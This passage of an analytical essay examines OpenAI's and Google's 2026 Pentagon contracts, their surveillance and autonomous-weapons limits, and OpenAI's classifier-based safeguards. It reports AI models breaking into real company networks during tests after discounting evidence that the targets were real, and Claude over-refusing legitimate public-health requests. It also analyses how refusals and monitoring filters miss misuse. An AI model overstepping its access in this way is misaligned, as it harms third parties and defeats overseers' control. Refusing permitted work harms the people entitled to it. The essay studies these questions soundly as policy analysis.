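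Rozenshtein, who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, thought OpenAI might know that the red lines are fake and want them for public relations, or might understand its contract differently from the Pentagon. He told The Intercept that only publishing the whole contract could show which was true. Mulligan, who had promised a fuller explanation of the terms, told a user the next day that she was not "obligated to share contract language". Some secrecy is reasonable in a contract for classified networks, but OpenAI had already published the passages it thought most reassuring.

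OpenAI has maintained that the signed agreement reflects all three red lines, as spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept in September. In July, OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) had called them "contractual restrictions" and introduced a set of principles that also cover the company's work for the Pentagon.

Those principles define the red lines more fully, and in places more loosely. They oppose "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of a government's own population. Including "analysis" counters the argument that searching stored data doesn't count, and would help against the protest query. But the Pentagon could reply that its lawyers had authorized the query and that the analyst's task constrained it.

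In its July principles, OpenAI opposes weapons systems that select and attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", language close to the Pentagon's directive. The principles do not require a person to decide on each action, so commanders could approve the type of target, the area and the duration in advance and let the system operate within those limits. Such a system seems to fit the principles, but it is hard to reconcile with the February red line against any use "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI nevertheless describes the principles and the red line as consistent. It can also revise the principles without the Pentagon's agreement, and nothing it has published makes them part of the contract.

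### The promise about the NSA

OpenAI also announced on 2 March that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services. This could matter more than the surveillance wording, because a ban on particular users is easier to apply than a ban on surveillance. The NSA and the DIA are also among the agencies most likely to run the kind of query described above.

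It is unclear whether the promise is in the contract. A Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI amending deal with Pentagon, CEO Altman says* (2026), described it as one of the additions to the deal, citing Altman. But the new contract language OpenAI quoted does not include it. Carson told The Intercept that he did not believe the provision was there, partly because it would keep OpenAI's tools out of urgent intelligence work on the war with Iran. The contract document The Intercept later obtained cannot settle this because it is dated 27 February, three days before the announcement.

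The company had already made a similar claim about the original contract. According to Brown, Mulligan told him that the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of the US Code that governs most NSA and CIA work. The military works mainly under Title 10, and the DIA works under both. Nolan reports that legal scholars see the boundary between the two as increasingly blurred, so an agency barred from using the model for Title 50 work might still analyze bought data under Title 10.

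Even a binding exclusion would leave ways around it. Laperruque asked whether intelligence staff on a joint task force could use the system, and whether the NSA could ask another part of the Pentagon to run a query on its behalf. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation of transparency* reports a $3.5 million contract for OpenAI to provide "AI platform training" to Cyber Command. The contract was active when OpenAI made the announcement. The same officer has led both Cyber Command and the NSA, and one who held both posts, Paul Nakasone, now sits on OpenAI's board. Cyber Command is a military command for cyber operations, so the contract does not break the promise as worded, but it shows how much the promise depends on the definition of an intelligence agency.

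OpenAI has not presented the exclusion as permanent. Its post says that serving those agencies would need "a new agreement", but Altman spoke of a "follow-on modification" to the existing agreement. The two sides could negotiate that modification in private. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA "if the right safeguards were in place". Brown supported the revised terms but wanted democratic rules in place before intelligence agencies got access.

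The July principles do not categorically rule out intelligence operations, and the post that introduced them does not list the NSA exclusion among the contractual restrictions. On 26 November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described the three red lines as still in force but also omitted the NSA exclusion.

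## The safeguards OpenAI runs itself, and the charge of "safety theater"

OpenAI also answers critics of its contract wording by saying that it runs the system. In its February post, it argued that its red lines were more enforceable than Anthropic's had been. The Pentagon can reach the models only through a cloud service, OpenAI's own filters screen the traffic, and OpenAI employees with security clearances stay involved. The company accused unnamed competitors of weakening their guardrails and relying on usage policies instead.

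Anthropic's lawsuit later gave that accusation some support. The judge found that only contract terms limited the Pentagon's use of Claude, and Anthropic said it could not see what its military users typed. A company that can monitor and block requests can act within seconds, while a contract claim can take months. Tillipman criticizes much of OpenAI's deal but accepts that these technical controls may be the deal's most meaningful protection, at least "on paper".

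### What each control can catch

In a cloud deployment, the model stays on remote servers and users send it requests over a network. An edge deployment puts a copy on a device such as a drone or an aircraft. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Altman told staff on 27 February that OpenAI would stay off edge systems and would decide which models went where. Staying off edge systems helps because OpenAI can change or shut off a model on a server it controls, but could not monitor or withdraw a copy flying over a battlefield.

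OpenAI also argues that its cloud restriction rules out fully autonomous weapons, because they would need a copy of the model on the device. That holds for a drone that must keep choosing targets after an enemy jams its radio. It is much less clear for a weapon with a working connection, because a model on a server could pick targets from camera feeds and pass them to separate software that launches the missiles. The Washington Post reported that Claude, which also ran on a network, was proposing targets in the war on Iran. If an officer approved each one, that was because of the Pentagon's procedures, not the location of the servers.

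The restriction also covers only this agreement. According to TechRadar, OpenAI employees revealed that the Pentagon had used the company's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud while OpenAI's terms banned military use. Microsoft had a license to the technology, and its service was not subject to OpenAI's policies. OpenAI's February post does not mention access through Azure.

The safety stack begins with the model's training. OpenAI says it is not giving the Pentagon models without safety training, and Altman told staff that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. A refusal could stop an analyst who asks outright for protesters' home addresses. But a model normally has access only to the current conversation, not to the rest of the office's work.

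Classifiers can analyze many conversations together if the operator designs them to. OpenAI can update them without retraining the model, so they could detect a misuse that nobody foresaw when the parties signed. They suit the surveillance limit best, because monitoring a whole population takes a lot of computing and would show up as heavy traffic in the logs. Lawful foreign intelligence work produces heavy traffic too, so OpenAI could use the logs only to decide where to ask questions.

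OpenAI's cleared employees could ask how the system is being used, and an engineer working beside an analyst may know which database the analyst is using and for what mission. A contract document dated 27 February, which The Intercept obtained through its lawsuit, provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at the combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations. Their job is to help government employees set up and use the system, not to inspect them. An engineer who depends on a command's goodwill would find it awkward to report that command to head office. Secrecy rules would also limit whom the engineer could tell, even within OpenAI.

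OpenAI separately promised to keep cleared safety researchers "in the loop". It did not say in its post how many there are, which records they can read, or whether they can stop a particular use of its models.

Some of these controls did not exist when OpenAI announced them. Glover (2026) points out in *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* that the company had until then served the government only on unclassified work. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that the technical enforcement relied partly on systems OpenAI still planned to build. Two days later Connie LaRossa, who leads OpenAI's US national security policy, said the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The two sides had allowed three months to settle the technical mechanisms and the situations in which the Pentagon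 would use the models. OpenAI's February claim to have more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement was therefore partly a forecast. OpenAI wrote about its Pentagon work again in July, after those three months, but did not describe what the two sides had settled.

In February OpenAI had written that its setup would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed the red lines. The principles it published in July, which apply to the Pentagon work, are looser. In them, OpenAI wrote that government officials should oversee high-risk uses, with audit logs and misuse classifiers as a supplement "where the risk warrants", and that its own visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive environments. A classified military network is surely one of those environments. OpenAI gives a respectable reason for this position, that an unelected company is the wrong body to oversee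 a government. But if OpenAI cannot see how the military uses its models, it cannot verify that nobody crosses its red lines.

Even with full visibility, OpenAI would be checking a contract that earns it money. Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She was discussing the risk forecasts that the Pentagon buys from AI companies, but the objection applies here too. In October OpenAI told California's governor that it supported mandatory annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. An auditor with a security clearance could in principle test the military controls, but neither of OpenAI's posts about its Pentagon work provides for one.

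### Amodei's memo

Hours after OpenAI announced its agreement, Amodei wrote a 1,600-word memo to Anthropic's staff, which The Information published on 4 March. The Decoder quotes him as writing that safeguards of this kind are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military applications.

His main reasons were technical. A model lacks the information to tell whether a person will review its output before a strike, whether the data it is analyzing came from Americans or foreigners, or whether the people in the data consented to its use. He added that refusals are unreliable and that users often get around them.

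Amodei introduced the percentages as "our general sense". By his own account, he wrote the memo on 27 February, the day before OpenAI published its description of the controls, so he was judging a type of safeguard he knew from his own negotiations. Palantir had offered both companies a classifier that would supposedly block certain uses. Amodei wrote that Palantir had assumed Anthropic's problem was unhappy employees, who needed "something that placates them". A person who knew OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon business, so the anecdote is not evidence about OpenAI's own filters.

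Albergotti reported that OpenAI's leaders spent months considering whether employees would accept ChatGPT on GenAI.mil. This fits Amodei's suspicion about OpenAI's motives, but a filter that reassures employees may still block a forbidden request.

The rest of the memo was angry. Amodei accused Altman of undercutting public support for Anthropic to make it easier for the administration to punish the company. He attributed the administration's hostility partly to money, contrasting Anthropic with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who reportedly gave $25 million with his wife to a pro-Trump political fund. He also called OpenAI's employees "sort of a gullible bunch".

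On 5 March Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, apologized for the memo's tone. He said he had written it on a difficult day, that it did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that it was out of date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*, described this as walking the memo back, while Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) stressed the memo's criticism of the administration. Amodei did not mention the percentages or his technical reasons in the apology, so he did not specifically retract them. They should be judged on their merits, bearing in mind that they came from a competitor who had just lost the business.

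OpenAI had already published its reply when the memo leaked. It wrote that it was "confident that this cannot happen", meaning mass surveillance or autonomous weapons powered by its models. It based that confidence on the filters, the contract and existing law together, with its own staff as extra assurance. Amodei's points about information a model lacks therefore don't refute OpenAI's claim by themselves, since an employee may know where a dataset came from. Amodei had also conceded that the measures were not useless.

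Anthropic's contractual ban binds officials, who know where their data came from and who approves a strike, but the company may never find out if they break it. With a filter, OpenAI can see the request but not those facts. Amodei argues that an explicit ban applies even when the software is fooled. OpenAI's best answer is that Anthropic had no way to check whether the Pentagon was obeying its ban.

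### How well software judges context

A model can't check whether a person will review and approve its output before it is used, even if its instructions say so. For example, if an officer asks a model to rank ten vehicles by how likely each is to be a missile launcher, the model returns the same list whether the officer studies it for an hour or a program fires at the top three.

OpenAI's own documents support Amodei on this point. In the July principles, OpenAI declined to draw a line between offensive and defensive operations because the difference can depend on an operation's "purpose, context, and intended effects", most of which a user never types. OpenAI also warned that human reviewers may defer to the system or lack the time to assess what it produces. It proposed helping governments design tools that make review and shutdown practical. Such tools could do more than a refusal, because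 they can require an approval before anything else happens. But OpenAI can count on that requirement only if it controls the software that connects its model to the weapons.

The origin of data is just as hard to judge from a request. A filter could catch a request for phones near a protest in an American city, because the request names the city. But a table of device numbers and coordinates may not show who owns the phones, and it usually won't show whether the government bought the data or had a warrant. OpenAI also cannot block all surveillance. Goldman reported that its leaders told staff on 27 February that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal, and that they seemed to accept that security agencies cannot do their jobs without it. The filter therefore has to separate foreign surveillance from domestic surveillance, often when the request doesn't show whose data it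 contains.

Models have misjudged context both by refusing legitimate requests and by taking harmful actions. In 2025, Claude was too strict when it turned down some requests from US public health researchers who had good reason to ask. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a more serious kind of error, in which their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. Khlaaf cited these disclosures to The Intercept when she questioned whether the companies were fit to help build military guardrails. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic's review of its own cases, found that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the targets were real.

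Those break-ins were unintended and did not test OpenAI's military filters. But they support Amodei's general point, because the models acted on a false description of their situation even when they had evidence against it. A military user's description of a task could also be wrong by accident, because of haste or a mislabeled file.

Classifiers could also raise mostly false alarms, because forbidden requests are probably rare. Suppose the military sends a million requests a day, 100 of them cross a red line, and a classifier catches 95 of those but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day and 95 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. If the classifier blocked everything it flagged, it would block about 10,000 legitimate military requests a day. If it only alerted staff, and each alert took ten minutes to check, the checking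 would take about 210 people working eight-hour days. OpenAI could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more forbidden requests. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's posts give no real ones.

A filter that misses most forbidden requests can still catch an office that makes many of them. Suppose it caught only one in five, borrowing Amodei's 20 percent, which was not a detection rate. An office that made 50 such requests would have about a 1 in 70,000 chance of escaping every time, provided that each miss was independent of the others. This is a good reason not to dismiss imperfect filters, especially against a surveillance program that runs for months. But the misses may not be independent. If a filter misses one request because it cannot tell that the data came from a broker, it will probably miss the other 49 for the same reason.

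Because of these limits, OpenAI's controls are more useful against obvious misuse than against misuse that looks like ordinary military work. Targeting and the analysis of large datasets are routine for armed forces, and such work can cross the red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

### When a filter blocks a lawful request

Tillipman asks what happens if the safety stack blocks a use that the contract's "all lawful purposes" language permits. Suppose the Pentagon's lawyers consider the search for phones at a Syrian militant compound lawful, even though it also turns up a dozen phones in Ohio, but OpenAI's classifier detects the American locations and blocks the answer.

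OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack, but it has not published a clause that gives it this right. The published terms require use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", and OpenAI could argue that its filters are among them. The Pentagon could reply that a recently updated filter is not well established, and that the contract entitles the Pentagon to every lawful use.

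Altman told staff two things that are hard to reconcile. According to a leaked transcript in Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman warns Elon Musk’s xAI could tell the Pentagon*, he said that agencies could not force a model to perform a task it refuses. At the same staff meeting on 3 March, he also said, "You do not get to make operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Sam Altman Tells Staff OpenAI Has No Say Over Pentagon Decisions*. He said the Pentagon would listen to OpenAI's technical expertise but did not want its opinion on whether a military action was a good idea.

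The two assurances are compatible as long as OpenAI sets general rules in advance. They conflict in the Syrian case, because an officer waiting for the answer would see the block as interference in an operation, and lifting it would also be an operational decision by OpenAI. Anthropic had faced the same difficulty. Amodei also insisted that its limits left operational decisions to the military, but he did not persuade the Pentagon.

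It is therefore unclear why the Pentagon would accept from OpenAI what it refused from Anthropic. Tillipman's explanation is that OpenAI's terms leave the interpretation of the law to the government and remove the risk that a supplier will disable the system mid-operation. But a supplier that can update its filters at any time still poses that risk. Perhaps the Pentagon expected the filters to block very little of what it wanted to do, or expected to win any argument about them, or both.

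The Pentagon's policy gives it reason to object to OpenAI's safeguards. In his January memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this wording can reasonably cover filters and refusals as well as contract terms.

In practice, OpenAI would prevail at first, because a blocked request stays blocked until someone with access to the filter changes it. The Pentagon could then ask OpenAI to loosen the filter, and could switch suppliers if OpenAI declined. It could also cite the appeals court's September ruling, which treated trained-in refusals as grounds for excluding a supplier. Altman seemed to understand that the arrangement depends on goodwill. He hoped that OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them", as CNN (2026)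 reported. OpenAI can more easily keep safeguards the government dislikes when its models are better than its competitors', and it would lose some of that leverage if a competitor caught up.

### The released contract files

The contract may settle this question in its "System Oversight" section, which the government blacked out before releasing the 27 February document to The Intercept. The section could give OpenAI the right to inspect logs and update classifiers, or it could equally set out how the Pentagon supervises OpenAI's engineers. It is unclear from the heading who oversees whom.

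The released Google and xAI papers contain no such section, but they also do not include the two companies' classified-network agreements, so they are weak evidence that OpenAI won something its competitors did not.

Another file, numbered P00003, caused more trouble for OpenAI. In this updated version of the company's 2025 prototype agreement, the Pentagon seeks a custom model with "minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also received a separate form, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number.

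OpenAI and the Pentagon both deny that the phrase is in the final contract. OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the Pentagon had agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected the draft wording.

The government's conduct in the lawsuit made this harder to accept. The Intercept had asked only for final, signed documents and had told the Pentagon to leave out drafts. None of the papers it received was labeled a draft. The Justice Department lawyer had confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed contract. After The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew that answer and said the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the under secretary for research and engineering, then suggested that there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" between the released files and the real contract.

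The signed form is strong evidence that the two sides concluded an agreement numbered P00003 on 6 February. It is weaker evidence that the final agreement included this clause, because a draft and the final version could carry the same number. An official picking the wrong file could explain the confusion, and so could the company and the department both wanting to disown an embarrassing term. The Intercept disclosed that it has its own dispute with OpenAI over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT. But the signed version of P00003 would show whether the clause was included, whatever anyone's motives are.

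If OpenAI did sign the clause, the effect would depend on which requests the model stopped refusing. A military model has to discuss weapons and casualties, and Anthropic also built its government version of Claude to refuse less. OpenAI could reduce refusals on these subjects while keeping them for its red lines, and its classifiers and staff could continue as before. The clause would still be awkward for OpenAI, which wrote three weeks after the form was signed that it had always been "unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to enhance performance on national security work".

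By OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon asked for a model that seldom refuses, so OpenAI knew before the February agreement that its customer saw refusals as a defect. The Pentagon told The Intercept that it would provide the correct document but gave no date, and there was no public sign of it by early December 2026.

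## Google's classified agreement: limits without a veto

In April 2026, two months after OpenAI's deal, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks. The two sides signed on 27 April, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). The Information, a technology news site, reported the terms the next day. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026) noted that the site's description relied on a single anonymous source.

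### The reported terms

The agreement lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". According to Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons (choosing targets counts too) "without appropriate human oversight and control". Anthropic had tried to exclude the same two uses. Another term denies Google any right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

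Google has confirmed much less than this. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had amended its contract with the Pentagon and was providing access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model. Google Public Sector, the arm that sells to governments, called the deal an extension of a November agreement, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. It is unclear whether the November agreement was a FAR contract or an OT, and therefore how the two sides would settle a dispute.

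A Pentagon official confirmed the "lawful use" wording to the Washington Examiner (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026). Neither side has publicly confirmed the no-veto term or the duty to adjust safety settings. Google's public statement does echo the sentence about the two uses in opposing them only "without appropriate human oversight".

### "Should not" and "shall not"

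In a contract, "shall" creates a duty, and the other side can claim a remedy if a party fails to perform it. "Should" normally expresses a recommendation. The FAR has long defined it as an expected course of action unless inappropriate in the circumstances. Charlie Bullock of LawAI concluded that Google's wording "imposes no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon", according to Transformer's *Google's Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*.

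Suppose a military unit connects Gemini to a group of drones, which fire at the targets Gemini selects without anyone approving them. If the contract had an unqualified "shall not", the Pentagon would be in breach, and Google could claim money, ask for a ruling on the term and perhaps end the agreement. Under "should not", the Pentagon has only ignored a recommendation, so Google has no claim for breach.

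The no-veto term separately addresses whether Google can stop an operation in progress. A contract could combine a firm ban with a no-veto term, leaving the supplier unable to interrupt a mission but able to bring a claim afterwards. Google's reported terms give it neither power. Because of the word "lawful", Google could still object to an illegal operation, but it would first have to find out about it.

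If Gemini's filters blocked the drone unit's requests, the government could ask Google to help change them. Bullock thinks the contract appears to oblige Google to remove any technical safeguard that interferes with a lawful purpose, whereas OpenAI says it keeps control of its safety stack. The duty may be milder in practice. Commercial filters can block legitimate government work, as the CDC found with Claude, and it is unclear whether Google could refuse a particular request.

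The "should not" sentence could still have some legal use, because the Pentagon agreed to it and judges interpret unclear terms in light of what both sides evidently meant. If the government asked Google to remove a filter that blocks bulk profiling of Americans, Google could argue that its duty to adjust filters does not extend to a use both sides had agreed the system was not intended for. The Pentagon would reply that the profiling was lawful and that the contract covers every lawful purpose. The Pentagon has the stronger argument, because judges rarely let a statement of intent override a clear permission, but the sentence would give Google some leverage in negotiations.

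The wording could also protect Google from blame. If Gemini picked the wrong target and someone sued, Google could say it had warned the customer in writing that the system was not intended for that work. A seller that mainly wanted to limit its liability might write much the same sentence as one that wanted to restrain its customer.

### Human oversight or a flat prohibition

Replacing "should" with "shall" would not have given Google the limits that Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans regardless of who supervised it. The phrase about human oversight in Google's sentence can apply to surveillance as well as weapons. Under that reading, the Pentagon could profile millions of Americans as long as an officer properly supervised the program. Google's lawyers could argue that the phrase applies only to weapons, making the surveillance limit absolute, but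 Google's public statement has the same ambiguity.

The reference to human oversight addresses the actual worry about weapons, but "appropriate" is undefined, as it is in the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, said that appropriate oversight need not put a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. Approval in advance might be enough, as it seems to be under OpenAI's July principles. Unlike OpenAI's published weapons clause, Google's mentions target selection, so it could apply to software that chooses targets for a separate weapon.

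Google itself proposed the loose qualifier during the negotiations, suggesting language against both uses without "appropriate" human oversight and control, according to The Information's earlier report, *Google and Pentagon Discuss Classified AI Deal*. It is unclear whether Google also proposed "should not" or whether the Pentagon softened a firmer draft.

Unlike a flat ban on autonomous weapons, a limit based on human oversight could allow missile defense from the start, if the parties defined the oversight they wanted. Anthropic's ban caused problems over missile defense, and by Emil Michael's account, the company could only offer exceptions case by case.

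Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google's AI lab DeepMind, tried to write such a definition. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his 25-page proposal, which would have barred untargeted profiling and AI targeting without human control, while allowing missile defense. A review body would have advised Google's leaders on contracts, and a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed any decision to overrule it. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive at the time, referred Turner to two senior policy staff, who never gave him an assessment. Google later told Business Insider that it had been receptive to his ideas, according to the Romanian report *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* (Antena 3). Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, but thinks Google could then have turned down the deal.

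### Google's defense

The spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that providing API access to Google's commercial models, "with industry-standard practices and terms", was a responsible approach to supporting national security. Such terms had become standard. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all agreed to similar ones. But the Pentagon created that standard by demanding it and shutting out Anthropic, the one major AI lab that refused, so the fact that the terms were standard does not show that they were responsible.

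Google's terms also appear looser than OpenAI's. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, called them "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock agreed that OpenAI's contract seemed to include a guarantee on domestic surveillance that Google's lacked, but cautioned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that other clauses might undermine the guarantee.

The argument about API access depends on where the model runs. If the Pentagon's requests went to Google's own data centers, Google could in principle screen them. Turner thinks that setup is very unlikely for classified work. He guesses that Google installs servers inside an isolated military network that sends nothing back. Google announced in May 2025 that customers could run Gemini on its systems for secret and top secret work, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon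 AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Those systems include an "air-gapped" appliance, which has no connection to outside networks. This makes Turner's guess plausible but does not prove it. API access does mean that Google is supplying a general product, not building a weapon to order.

Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values win out. Turner replied that Google could do this and still refuse particular uses. Google told the BBC that it reviews public-sector contracts against its usage policies and AI principles. Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind researcher who resigned in October, told the BBC that this oversight was not meaningful or sufficient for classified settings. If a contract allows any lawful purpose, people reviewing its terms before signing cannot examine how the technology will be used.

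### The employee protests of 2018 and 2026

On the day Google signed, employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". The letter had about 560 signatures when the first reports appeared and around 1,000 by early May, a small share of Google's nearly 195,000 employees. However, The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon's classified AI deal* reported that the early signers included more than 20 directors and vice presidents.

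There is no sign that the letter changed any term of the deal. Google did not announce the agreement to its staff, who learned of it from news stories shared in group chats. The closest it came was a note in an internal newsletter supporting the "consensus" on lawful use.

In 2018, employee protest helped end Google's part in Project Maven. Roughly 4,000 employees eventually signed a protest letter and several resigned, but Google gave way only when the contract, worth just a few million dollars, came up for renewal. The 2026 letter came too late to use the same opportunity, and Google has not announced when the current agreement will come up for renewal.

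Employees had been pressing Google since February, so timing does not fully explain the failure. More than 900 had publicly urged the company to support Anthropic's red lines. Turner gathered about 250 signatures on a private petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner doubts that he threatened to resign over Google's own deal. Dean left Google in August, and Turner notes that no public information links his departure to the agreement.

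Refusing the Pentagon had become much riskier for Google by 2026. The Pentagon had just tried to cut Anthropic off from its defense customers, and Google's competitors had already signed, so the Pentagon could easily replace Gemini. Google also had more government business to lose, including its share of the Pentagon's cloud contract.

Employees had also lost some of their ability to organize. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had responded to that protest by closing many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that layoffs across the industry had weakened workers' bargaining power. In 2024 Google fired more than two dozen employees after protests against its work for Israel. Employees in 2026 also could not hold the company to its written pledge on weapons and surveillance, because Google had removed it the year before.

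OpenAI changed its surveillance wording within days, but it was facing a customer boycott as well as unhappy staff. Google's agreement drew less attention, and a DeepMind researcher told Nolan that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. Several employees later resigned over the deal, including Turner in June and Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, in October. Liguori also objected to Google's work for Israel, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Google has not announced any change to the agreement in response.

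The 2018 protest had a lasting effect on the Pentagon's view of Google. In March 2026 the New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that some officials were reluctant to rely on the company because it had dropped Maven and might withdraw again. This may be one reason the Pentagon wanted the no-veto term in writing. But the protest did not stop Maven. Palantir took it over, and the military has used it to select targets in the war on Iran.

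### The drone swarm contest

Google did turn down one piece of weapons work in 2026. On 11 February it told the government that it was withdrawing from a $100 million Pentagon prize contest, in which it had already advanced, to build software that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones with spoken commands such as "left". It officially cited a lack of "resourcing", but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, The Next Web reported. The withdrawal became public on 28 April, the day after Google signed the classified agreement.

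Google had made a similar choice before. According to Turner, its 2018 principles led it to drop a bid for a $10 billion contract that year.

A company that sets a limit by declining work avoids most of the problems with contract terms. The Pentagon cannot breach the limit, no judge has to interpret it, and Google does not need access to a classified network to know that its engineers are not building the software. But another contestant can build the software, and Google can change its mind without anyone's approval.

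The method also works only when Google knows the purpose of the work before it starts. The contest was openly about controlling drones, so the reviewers knew what they were rejecting. Turner credits Google for the review, but asks how the company can weigh benefits against harms when it cannot know which lawful purposes Gemini will serve. Under the reported terms of the April agreement, the Pentagon could use Gemini to help plan a drone attack without telling Google.

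## The US government's "any lawful use" clause and the attempts to legislate instead

Google accepted wording that the Pentagon had already decided to demand from every supplier. *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a memo Hegseth signed on 9 January, gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract through which it buys AI services. In March the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for civilian agencies, but it dropped the broadest term after contractors complained. Some members of Congress want to set the limits by law instead, but the defense bill most likely to include them had not passed by mid-November.

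### The Pentagon's order

Hegseth's main reason was speed. He described military AI as a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He also wanted the military to use the newest models within 30 days of their public release. The order on lawful use appears in a short paragraph about "responsible AI", which also bans models with ideological tuning. Hegseth gave no example of a usage policy that had delayed an operation. He also did not make the argument he later used against Anthropic in February, that elected leaders, not companies, should make military decisions.

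Two other orders in the memo could weaken the safeguards in existing contracts. Hegseth told the department's AI office to align all existing AI policy guidance with the memo. He also told the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, to set up a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed testing and certification among the things that slow the department.

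The board's power could extend to Directive 3000.09, which OpenAI's weapons clause mostly depends on. Hegseth did not mention or exempt the directive, though waiving it would be a much bigger step than speeding up a software approval. If the board waived the directive's testing rules, OpenAI would have to rely on its argument that the contract locked in the 2023 version.

The Pentagon has largely carried out the order with the leading AI companies, because the major labs other than Anthropic have accepted lawful-use terms. But the order also covers office software with AI features and products, like Palantir's, that use another company's model. There is no public sign that the department finished a standard clause for all of these by July. Under the usual terms for commercial purchases, the government needs the supplier's written agreement to change an existing contract, so some suppliers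 may keep their old terms until renewal.

### The draft clause for civilian agencies

The GSA published its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, a week after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude. The draft would have given agencies an irrevocable license to use a seller's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the seller's "discretionary policies". Sellers would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the internal numbers that determine its behavior.

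The draft restricted filters more than trained refusals. Suppose an immigration agency gives a model a table of phone locations and asks which phones visit a certain mosque every Friday. Under the draft, the seller would be in breach if its classifier blocked the request because the usage policy forbids surveillance. If the model declined because of its training, the agency could complain, but the seller could reply that it had no duty to retrain the model. The D.C. Circuit later treated trained refusals as a reason to exclude a supplier from military work.

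The draft would also have overridden the seller's own terms, including its usage policy, wherever the two conflicted. A reseller or a company like Palantir would have been responsible for making the model's developer comply. The government's demands would therefore have applied to the developer even when it sold through an intermediary, although the developer's limits do not automatically apply to the agency in such sales.

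The draft would have made it hard for sellers to detect misuse. Their employees could look at government data, which included prompts and logs, only when strictly necessary to run the system or respond to an incident, and they could not use it to inform "business decisions". Read literally, that could stop a company that noticed the mosque query from ending the contract because of it. There are good reasons to keep a supplier's staff from seeing the tax and medical records that agencies hold, but the draft had no exception for cleared reviewers checking for misuse.

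The only way around the clause was for an agency and a seller to agree, when placing an order, to revise several parts of it, including the license and the rule on refusals. An agency could have accepted Anthropic's two prohibitions this way, but a seller could not have insisted on them.

### What the comments changed

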